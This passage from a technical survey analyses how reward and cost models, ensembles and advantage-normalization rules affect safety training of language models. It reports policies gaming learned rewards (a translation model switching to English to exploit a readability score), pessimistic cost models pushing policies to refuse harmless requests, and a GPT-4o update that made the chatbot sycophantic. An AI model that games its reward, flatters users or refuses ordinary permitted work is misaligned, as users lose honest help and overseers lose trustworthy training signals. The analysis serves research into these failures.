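Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found that a reward model's accuracy on safety held up better under random label noise than its accuracy in other categories, which seems to contradict the case for worrying about noisy labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compare two answers on a seven-level scale from significantly worse to significantly better. They replaced some of the labels with random levels and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

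| Labels replaced | Safety | Chat | Chat (hard) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.7 | 94.1 | 72.8 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 88.5 | 93.0 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 87.8 | 89.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| 75% | 74.3 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 72.4 |
| 100% | 48.0 | 54.2 | 44.1 | 66.8 |

With half the labels replaced, safety accuracy fell by only two points, the smallest loss in any category. But with 75% replaced, it fell by 15 points, more than the seven-point loss in chat. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, safety still scored 81.5% at that level, compared with 87.3% without noise. The reasoning scores rise and fall so irregularly that small differences in the table probably mean little.

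The noise was also milder than a 50% replacement rate might seem. Only three of the seven levels reverse a given preference, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. This is roughly comparable to the 20% flips in the SelectiveRM experiment. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved every label up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, average accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise.

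A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. If random label flips shrink the gap between two scores from 2.94 to 1.21, the model still orders the pair correctly, so its accuracy is unchanged. However, a policy trained on both reward and cost also depends on the size of the gap.

The results also depend on the test pairs. Many of RewardBench's safety pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer, and these differ so much that a model can tell them apart even after the gap between their scores has shrunk. This is probably also why the random flips in SAFER did so little damage, since Shi and colleagues used the same benchmark. A policy in training produces harder cases, such as two partial refusals that differ in one dangerous detail.

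Finally, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn to tell refusals from harmful answers when HelpSteer2's helpfulness labels are corrupted, but not that a cost model can learn from equally noisy harm labels.

### Ranking answers or classifying them

Even correct labels can lead to a poor cost model if the training method uses them badly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) criticizes how Safe RLHF learns costs from comparisons. If both answers in a pair are harmless, the cost model still has to give one of them a higher cost, which may end up above zero, the threshold for unsafe. The paper argues that the comparisons outweigh the safety labels because there are more of them. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and 20 answers form 190. In the paper's counterexample, five answers are enough to push a harmless one into the unsafe region.

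The loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison, so adding comparisons adds label terms as fast as ranking terms. This weakens the argument that rankings outweigh labels because there are more of them. In principle, a model can also fit both. For example, costs of −1 and −3 rank two harmless answers and still mark both as harmless, since both are below zero. But in practice, a model that can't fit everything may get a safety label wrong if that lets it fit several rankings.

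Pandit and colleagues replace the comparisons with a classifier. They took LLaMA-2-7B-chat, added an output layer, and retrained its last six layers on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They use the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is unsafe as the cost. Any content that could help somebody do harm counts as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent.

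The team ran both cost models on Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts, and experts checked the answers that each model passed as safe. The classifier passed 786, of which the experts confirmed 714. Safe RLHF's cost model passed 94, of which they confirmed 86. The experts therefore confirmed about nine in ten of the answers each model passed, but Safe RLHF's model wrongly flagged at least 628 harmless ones. For example, it gave a positive cost to an answer that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advised against it.

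Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords. That fits the example, but a cost model whose scores were all too high would also flag nearly everything. In that case, a higher threshold would correctly pass many of the harmless answers. The classifier also had the advantage of learning the team's own definition of harm. Safe RLHF's cost model had been far more accurate on its own test data.

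On harmlessness, human judges preferred the resulting policy to Safe RLHF's in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and preferred Safe RLHF's in 455. On helpfulness, they preferred the resulting policy in 602 and Safe RLHF's in 503. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the classifier, because the method also replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit.

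One benefit of a classifier under a constraint is that its scores can't go below 0. Very safe answers therefore can't offset dangerous ones, as they can in Safe RLHF, and the average score estimates the violation rate. But this floor also makes the classifier more vulnerable to wrong labels. If annotators reverse 20% of labels at random, even an obviously harmless answer scores about 0.2, and no policy can meet a 2% limit. In Safe RLHF's cost model, the same flips would shrink the scores without moving the zero point. Comparisons also carry information that binary labels lack, such as which of two harmful answers is worse.

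### What disagreement between models measures

A single cost model doesn't indicate which of its scores are unreliable. One remedy is to score each answer with an *ensemble* of several models. Developers can train the models on the same labels with different random seeds, train each on a different part of the data, or start from different pretrained models. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so developers have to align the models' scores before comparing them, for example by subtracting each model's average.

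The policy can then train on a pessimistic score:

score = (mean R − k × spread of R) − λ × (mean C + k × spread of C)

The spread is the standard deviation across the models, and k sets the degree of caution, as in Wu and colleagues' safety critics.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models against a common failure in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. They ran the tests with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. In both cases, choosing the best of many sampled answers by a pessimistic score almost eliminated the failure. With PPO, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

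*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was more guarded. It found that ensembles of reward models beat single models, and that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But policies still learned to exploit both kinds of ensemble, because all the members made similar errors.

The covariance between the members' errors explains why. Suppose that n models each make errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, or a covariance of ρv. Then

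variance of the average's error = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

expected squared spread = v × (1 − ρ)

Only the independent part of the errors contributes to the spread. The shared part, ρv, stays in the average however many models the developer adds. For five models with v = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the average | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

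At a correlation of 0.9, the average's error is three times the spread. If every pair of models is equally correlated, the middle row matches Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which nine leading models are worth about two independent votes. Adding more such models would never raise the total above 2.3 votes.

A larger k doesn't solve this. It makes the penalty bigger wherever the models disagree, but adds nothing where they agree and are wrong.

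Disagreement among reward models is most informative about answers unlike those in their training data. If the labels don't determine an answer's score, models that started from different random parameters tend to extrapolate differently. Disagreement can also expose random labelling errors if the models learned from different parts of the data and so memorized different errors. Models that learned from the same labels may all memorize the same errors.

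Cost models trained on labels with the same systematic error agree with each other. If the coding assistant's judge never flags a skipped certificate check, every model trained on its labels will learn that skipping the check is harmless, and the spread will be close to zero. Similarly, given enough labels with 20% flipped, every model learns a gap of 1.21 instead of 2.94, and their agreement makes the wrong number look reliable.

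### Pessimism and contested answers

Designers who worry mainly about safety may apply pessimism to the cost alone. This penalizes harmless answers that look dangerous. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process. A helpful answer has a reward of 0.8, and three cost models estimate its probability of harm at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A refusal has a reward of 0.3, and all three models estimate its probability of harm at 0.02. Let λ and k both be 1.

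| | Helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average cost | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Spread of the cost | 0.36 | 0 |
| Score without pessimism | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Score with pessimism | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Without pessimism, the policy learns to answer even though one model is badly wrong, whereas adding pessimism makes it learn to refuse. Cost models usually give similar scores to a plain refusal, so pessimism about cost works much like a bonus for refusing. Subtracting the spread of the reward as well would penalize answers whose helpfulness is uncertain, but it wouldn't remove this bonus.

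Pessimism also uses up part of a constraint's limit. If the spread averages 0.01 and k is 2, a policy with no violations would already reach a 2% limit.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not measure disagreement among people. Suppose that 60% of annotators consider an answer about safer drug use harmful. With enough labels, every cost model trained on the full set predicts a probability of harm near 60%, so the spread is close to zero even though the annotators are divided.

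The spread reflects human disagreement only if the models are trained on labels from different people. If each model is trained on one group of annotators, and one group in five considers an answer harmful, the average cost is 0.2 and the spread is 0.4. With k at 1, pessimism raises the cost to 0.6, as if most groups objected. That may be the right policy for instructions on making a weapon, where a mistake could be disastrous. For a question about drug safety, it gives a minority nearly a veto, and the designer should choose that openly rather than get it as a side effect of k.

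Using disagreement to choose which answers people should check has fewer drawbacks. CleanRM's results suggest that a small set of correct labels can help a lot, and answers with a high spread are good candidates for checking. The audit also needs a random sample of the answers on which the models agree, because the spread doesn't reveal the errors they share.

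## How the optimizer weighs unequal signals

A cost model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still have little effect on the policy. Policy-gradient methods respond to differences between the scores of outputs, so a signal's effect also depends on how widely its scores vary.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a single reward. It defines *reward variance* as the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs that the current policy produces for a prompt. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are, unlike relative variance, which measures the sampling error of an estimate. Reward variance is low if all the likely outputs get nearly the same score, even when the reward model ranks them correctly.

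The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A policy can also learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, while it learns quickly from one that ranks almost every pair of outputs in the wrong order but gives a much higher score to one good output. This second result has been proved only for simple policies with a separate parameter for each output.

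In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. One training reward ranked answers in the same order as the true reward but shrank the gaps between their scores, which reduced its variance to 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, but they ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. The true reward rose significantly more slowly when the policy was trained with the low-variance reward than with the five less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

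High variance is not enough, however. When Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest rise in the true reward. The benefit of high variance can also be temporary. Under longer training with an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

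The coding assistant's cost has a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for its reward. At one violation in 10,000 outputs, the cost's variance would be 0.0001, so learning from the cost slows down as the policy gets safer. Group normalization would partly correct for this if the cost were the only signal, but it does not when the designer adds the reward and the cost together before normalizing.

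### Adding the signals before normalizing

Most GRPO projects with several signals compute one total per output, such as R − λC, and then normalize the totals within each group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how much each signal then influences the update. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of signal i after weighting, and σ that of the total. For large groups,

correlation of signal i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + sum of its covariances with the other signals) / (σ × σᵢ)

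If the signals are uncorrelated, this is simply σᵢ/σ. The signal that varies most has the most influence, whatever its importance.

With a perfect judge, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the coding assistant's reward and 0.05 for its weighted penalty. If harm and passing were unrelated, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.995 with the reward and 0.10 with the penalty. Because harmful programs pass more often, the two signals partly cancel, and the penalty's correlation with the advantage is only 0.02.

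The imperfect judge influences the update more than perfect labels do, and makes it worse. Its false alarms raise the penalty's standard deviation to 0.12 and the penalty's correlation with the advantage to 0.20, ten times its value under perfect labels. But the correlation between actual harmlessness and the advantage falls from 0.02 to slightly below zero, so training encourages violations, as the comparison of λJ with the extra pass rate already implied.

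Larger errors can also greatly weaken the reward's influence on the advantage. Suppose a cost model replaces the judge, and its scores equal the true cost plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The penalty's correlation with the advantage rises to 0.89, nearly all of it due to noise, and the reward's correlation falls from 0.995 to 0.44. The errors average out over many updates, but the policy learns its task more slowly.

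Ichihara and colleagues created a similar situation in a bandit problem, a task with a single step and a fixed set of actions. Each of the 50 actions had a hidden value that all three rewards depended on. The first reward added noise with a standard deviation of 10, the second added noise of 1 and subtracted a tenth of the first reward, and the third added noise of only 0.1. GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, although the third closely matched the hidden value. The first reward dominated the total, but only about 1% of the first reward's variance reflected differences between actions.

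Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately and adds the results:

Aᵢ = sum over signals of (signal − its group mean) / (its group standard deviation)

Separate normalization led to better actions faster, averaged over five runs. By a rough calculation, it raises the signal-to-noise ratio of the total from 0.3 to 2.3 at the start of training. This is a favourable case, because the noisiest reward also had the largest variance, so shrinking it removed mostly noise.

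Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, rewarding both accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores, and the policy could exploit them. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to write English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula rated highly because it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's output to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the model was trained with MO-GRPO.

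A better reward could have prevented much of this. When translating into Chinese, the GRPO model wrote 68.7% of its outputs in the wrong language, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO, which normalizes the rewards. After the researchers added a large penalty for this, both figures fell to about 1%, and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

### Normalizing each signal separately

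*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each signal in the same way, then normalizes the totals again over the whole batch, which keeps the size of the update stable as the number of signals grows. Its main argument is that GRPO loses information. Suppose two answers can each earn one point for correctness and one for format, and the first earns neither. GRPO gives the two answers the same advantages whether the second earns one point or both. Normalizing each signal separately makes the advantage twice as large when the second earns both.

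GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the reported tests. Over five runs on a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and produced the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A mathematics model trained to be correct and stay under 4,000 tokens scored 29.4% on AIME, a difficult competition, with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. GDPO answers also exceeded the length limit less often.

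The weights were still hard to set when the rewards had equal scales. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and both methods maximized it within about 100 steps. Halving its weight barely changed how often a larger model's answers were too long. That rate rose clearly only when the weight was cut to a quarter of its original value. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

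A designer could use the same idea for safety by giving the coding assistant its reward only if the judge does not flag the program. Harmful programs would then earn the reward 17.9% of the time (0.896 × 0.20) and harmless ones 47.1% of the time (0.496 × 0.95), so training would discourage violations without any λ. The condition does nothing about violations the judge never flags, which would still earn the reward 89.6% of the time.

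### One flag in a group of eight

Separate normalization corrects for the small scale of a rare cost, but it treats right and wrong flags alike. If the judge flags one program out of eight, the group's mean cost is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33. The normalized cost of the flagged program is

(1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = 2.65

so it contributes −2.65 to the advantage before weighting, and each of the other seven programs gains 0.38. In general, a lone flag in a group of G scores −√(G − 1). About 30% of the coding assistant's groups contain exactly one flag, and in roughly six out of seven of them it is a false alarm.

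The designer has to apply the weight λ after normalization, because multiplying the cost by λ first scales the standard deviation by the same factor and λ cancels. With a weight of 0.5 applied afterwards, the flag lowers the program's advantage by 1.32. Suppose four of the eight programs pass the checks, including the flagged one. Passing contributes +1 to the advantage, so the flagged program ends up at −0.32. If the signals are added before normalization, the same program gets +0.13. Separate normalization therefore discourages a flagged program that passes, even though most such programs are harmless.

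On average, though, the change makes training safer. For very large groups, the flags have a standard deviation of 0.233, and violating costs

λJ / 0.233 = 0.375 / 0.233 = 1.6

while the higher pass rate is worth 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The penalty is now twice the gain, whereas adding the signals first left the gain slightly ahead. Nothing about the judge has improved. The normalization has simply raised the effective λ from 0.5 to 1.07, and a designer could choose that value directly.

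Perfect labels would have a standard deviation of 0.0995 and a penalty of 5.0. The imperfect judge's penalty is 0.32 times as large because the correlation between its flags and true harm is 0.32. When the safety signals are scaled to the same variance, the useful part of each is proportional to its correlation with true harm, and the rest is noise.

In groups of eight, a lone flag counts for at most 2.65, however rare violations are, and groups without flags contribute nothing. The average penalty is therefore 0.92 with the imperfect judge and 1.30 with perfect labels, against a gain of 0.74. Training still discourages violations, but by a much smaller margin than in large groups.

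### When the weight is a multiplier

Under a constraint, the moving λ is supposed to control how strongly the policy avoids harm. Girgis and colleagues prove that adding the signals first interferes with this control. The weight that actually applies to each normalized cost is

effective weight = λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the total)

The total includes the reward and every cost, so raising one multiplier also changes the effective weights of all the other signals. The size of the change depends on how the signals vary together in each group. If the designer normalizes each signal before adding them up, each cost's effective weight is its multiplier, λ.

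In some groups, the multiplier λ has no effect on the advantages. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass and the judge flags one. The flagged program scores λ below the rest, and the standard deviation is 0.33λ, so λ cancels when the optimizer divides by the standard deviation. The flagged program's advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

This may explain the results in Girgis and colleagues' lava and battery grid. When the signals were added before normalization, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers. Once most episodes in a group earn the same reward, a single violation can account for most of the group's variance. With separate normalization, the violation rates rose towards the 1% limits as the multipliers fell, as a constraint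 is meant to allow. Results also varied less across the five runs.

In a driving benchmark, adding the signals before normalizing them had the opposite effect and enforced a constraint too weakly. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes. They rewarded progress and comfort and required 99% compliance on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. When they added the signals first, the weight on staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the car kept gaining progress and stayed on the road in only 88.7% of real scenes. Normalizing the signals separately raised this to 92.8%, still below the target, and reduced progress. The overall score, which is zero for any scene with a serious violation, rose from 0.743 to 0.774 in real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in synthetic ones.

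The constraint made a larger difference than whether the signals were added or normalized first. With equal fixed weights, the score in real scenes was 0.445 when the signals were added first and 0.490 when they were normalized first. Both are well below the 0.651 the model scored before reinforcement learning. Training directly on the overall score also failed, scoring 0.612, because any serious violation reduced the reward to zero and removed the information about everything else. The same could happen to a coding assistant rewarded only for unflagged programs, if flags were common.

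The third test used school mathematics problems. It rewarded short answers and set constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, signals added first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
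| GDPO, fixed weights | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

Normalizing the signals separately before adding them worked better than adding them first at every model size. At 7B, it also produced answers of 257 tokens instead of 120, so the gain came partly from giving up some of the brevity reward. PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as separate normalization at 7B but much worse at 3B.

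With separate normalization, the policy trades off normalized signals whose scales change as the policy changes. Girgis and colleagues do not claim that this preserves the original problem of maximizing reward under a cost limit. They calculated costs from exact rules, so their experiments test differences in scale but not in reliability.

### Five readings of variance

Normalizing each signal separately treats a difference in variance as a difference in units, like metres and feet, which the designer should remove. Other methods are based on different assumptions about variance, and some would reduce the weight of a rare cost.

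**High variance as a strong signal.** Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, argue that an objective whose scores vary widely within a group has more to teach, while low variance indicates noise. They multiply the weight of each normalized signal by its standard deviation and rescale the weights to add up to one. But multiplying by the standard deviation undoes the division by it, which leaves

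advantage = (total score − its group mean) / (sum of the weighted standard deviations)

DVAO's formula is the one GRPO uses for added signals, but with a larger denominator. Within any one group, DVAO ranks the answers in the same order as GRPO and gives each signal the same relative influence, but it makes smaller updates on prompts where the signals conflict or are unrelated.

A rare cost therefore still gets little weight. In the running example, the flags would get 19% of the weight. With a perfect judge, they would get 9%, because correct labels vary less than labels with many false alarms. The flags have the same relative influence as in GRPO, so training would still encourage violations.

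Jiang and colleagues report large gains from DVAO on mathematics and tool use. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with DVAO and 13.4% with GDPO. The untrained model scored 25.8%, so GDPO made it worse, which suggests that the GDPO run failed for some other reason. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, with 40.0% for DVAO and 42.6% for GDPO, averaged over two or three runs. They used a different model and length reward.

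**A high average as a finished task.** Wang and colleagues' own method reached 49.9% in that test. It normalizes the signals separately and then reduces the weight of any objective whose average score is close to its maximum:

new weight = old weight × (1 − average score as a share of the range)^γ

This makes sense for a format that the model has already mastered, but it would be dangerous for a safety score. The coding judge passes 94.25% of programs. With γ at 0.75, as Wang and colleagues set it, the large-group penalty for a violation would fall from 1.6 to 0.19, while the gain from passing more often would fall only from 0.8 to 0.48. Training would again encourage violations. Perfect labels would raise the average safety score to 99%, which would reduce the weight on safety even further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a policy keeps what it has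 already learned.

**A low score as a weakness.** Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, object to averaging because a good score on one objective can compensate for a serious failure on another. They replace the average of the normalized signals Z₁ to Z_M with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) × ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M]

When k is close to zero, this is the average of the scores, and when k is very large, it is the lowest score. When the scores differ only slightly, it is approximately their average minus k/2 times their variance across the objectives for one answer, not across answers.

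The flagged program that passed its checks has normalized scores of +1 for the task and −2.65 for safety. Their average is −0.82. With k at 2, their soft minimum is −2.30, so passing the checks hardly compensates for the flag. This stronger penalty is desirable if the flag is right, but if it is a false alarm, training discourages a good program almost three times as strongly as under averaging.

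In tests on medical questions, where an AI judge scored each answer on 5 to 17 criteria, RVPO helped most late in training. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with RVPO scored 0.254 at its best checkpoint and 0.217 at the end, averaged over five runs. The same model trained with GDPO scored 0.207 at its best checkpoint and 0.042 at the end.

Montero and colleagues also tested what happens when one signal is unreliable. On the criterion where a 3-billion-parameter model did worst, they flipped each label with 50% probability, which leaves no information in the labels. RVPO, which uses a soft minimum, gave this criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, while a strict minimum gave it 2.10 times. GDPO always gives each criterion an equal share. Neither kind of minimum accounts for a criterion's reliability, but the soft one limited the excess weight. Scores on HealthBench, the medical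 benchmark, changed by at most 0.008 across the methods and types of corruption, too little to distinguish from chance.

That result is only mildly reassuring for safety training. The corrupted criterion was one of many, whereas a safety judge is often one of two signals. The errors were also independent from answer to answer, so the policy could not learn to exploit them.

The same study shows that a designer can set a priority that has no effect. Each criterion had a weight, such as 1.0 for "Essential" or 0.3 for "Optional", which the standard method applied before normalizing. Because each criterion was scored as met or not met, normalizing cancelled the weights, and optional criteria counted as much as essential ones.

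Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that dividing by the standard deviation can do harm even with a single reward. They treat each score as a true value plus an error. If eight answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores differ mainly by error, and the division enlarges those differences to the same size as real differences on other prompts. With rewards from a learned model, removing the division raised GRPO's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a benchmark of general instructions and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards.

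Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO can also hurt, as when Liu and colleagues' tool-use model never learned the required format without it. Their format reward was an exact rule with a smaller range than the correctness reward, so the problem was scale. The division helps when a reliable signal is too small relative to the others, and hurts when the scores are noisy and tightly clustered.

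A learned cost model can have both properties. Its scores on eight harmless answers might range from −3.02 to −2.98, and separate normalization would make these small differences count as much as the gap between a refusal and a bomb recipe. If a cost model replaced the coding assistant's judge, most of the normalized cost signal would come from the 92% of groups without a violation. A perfect judge scoring 0 or 1 would produce a signal of zero in those groups.

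The table shows each rule applied to the coding assistant and its imperfect judge, assuming very large groups. The weight on the cost is 0.5 except under RVPO, which treats the two signals equally.

| Rule | What it assumes | Effect on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize (GRPO) | The designer has already chosen suitable scales | Encouraged |
| Normalize, then add (MO-GRPO, GDPO) | Differences in variance are differences in units | Discouraged |
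| Weight by standard deviation (DVAO) | High variance is a strong signal, low variance is noise | Encouraged |
| Weight by room for improvement (Wang and colleagues) | A high average means little is left to learn | Encouraged |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | The lowest score reflects a real weakness | Discouraged |
| Subtract the mean only (Li and colleagues) | Small differences within a group are mostly noise | Encouraged |

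The second and fifth rules do better here because they weight the cost more heavily, not because they detect harm better. A larger λ would also correct the first, third and last rows.

No rule based on variance alone can measure how reliable a signal is. Suppose one policy violates 5.75% of the time and a perfect judge flags every violation. Another policy violates 1% of the time, but an imperfect judge flags 5.75% of its outputs. Both sets of flags have the same mean and standard deviation, so any rule that uses only those figures gives them the same weight, even though all of the flags are correct in the first case and only 14% are correct in the second. People have to check a sample of the labels to tell the two cases apart.

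Separating the choice of scale from the choice of weight also helps. Ichihara and colleagues normalized with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured beforehand on one year's translation data. This prevented exploitation of the readability score about as well as normalizing within each group did. A fixed scale would also keep eight harmless answers with nearly equal costs from producing a full-strength signal. But the right scale differs between kinds of text, which made learning unstable when the training data changed. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that equal weights may be wrong when objectives differ in priority, as safety and style do, or when reward models differ in reliability.

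### The GPT-4o update

Changing one signal can weaken another even if the second signal and its weight stay the same. OpenAI described such a case in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. An April update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

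Ichihara and colleagues' theorem shows how large such a dilution can be. If a single reward determines the advantage and a designer adds an unrelated one with the same standard deviation, the first reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. If the new reward has twice the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.45. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the variances, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the change in GPT-4o came from dilution and how much from the preferences of the users who left ratings.

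OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.
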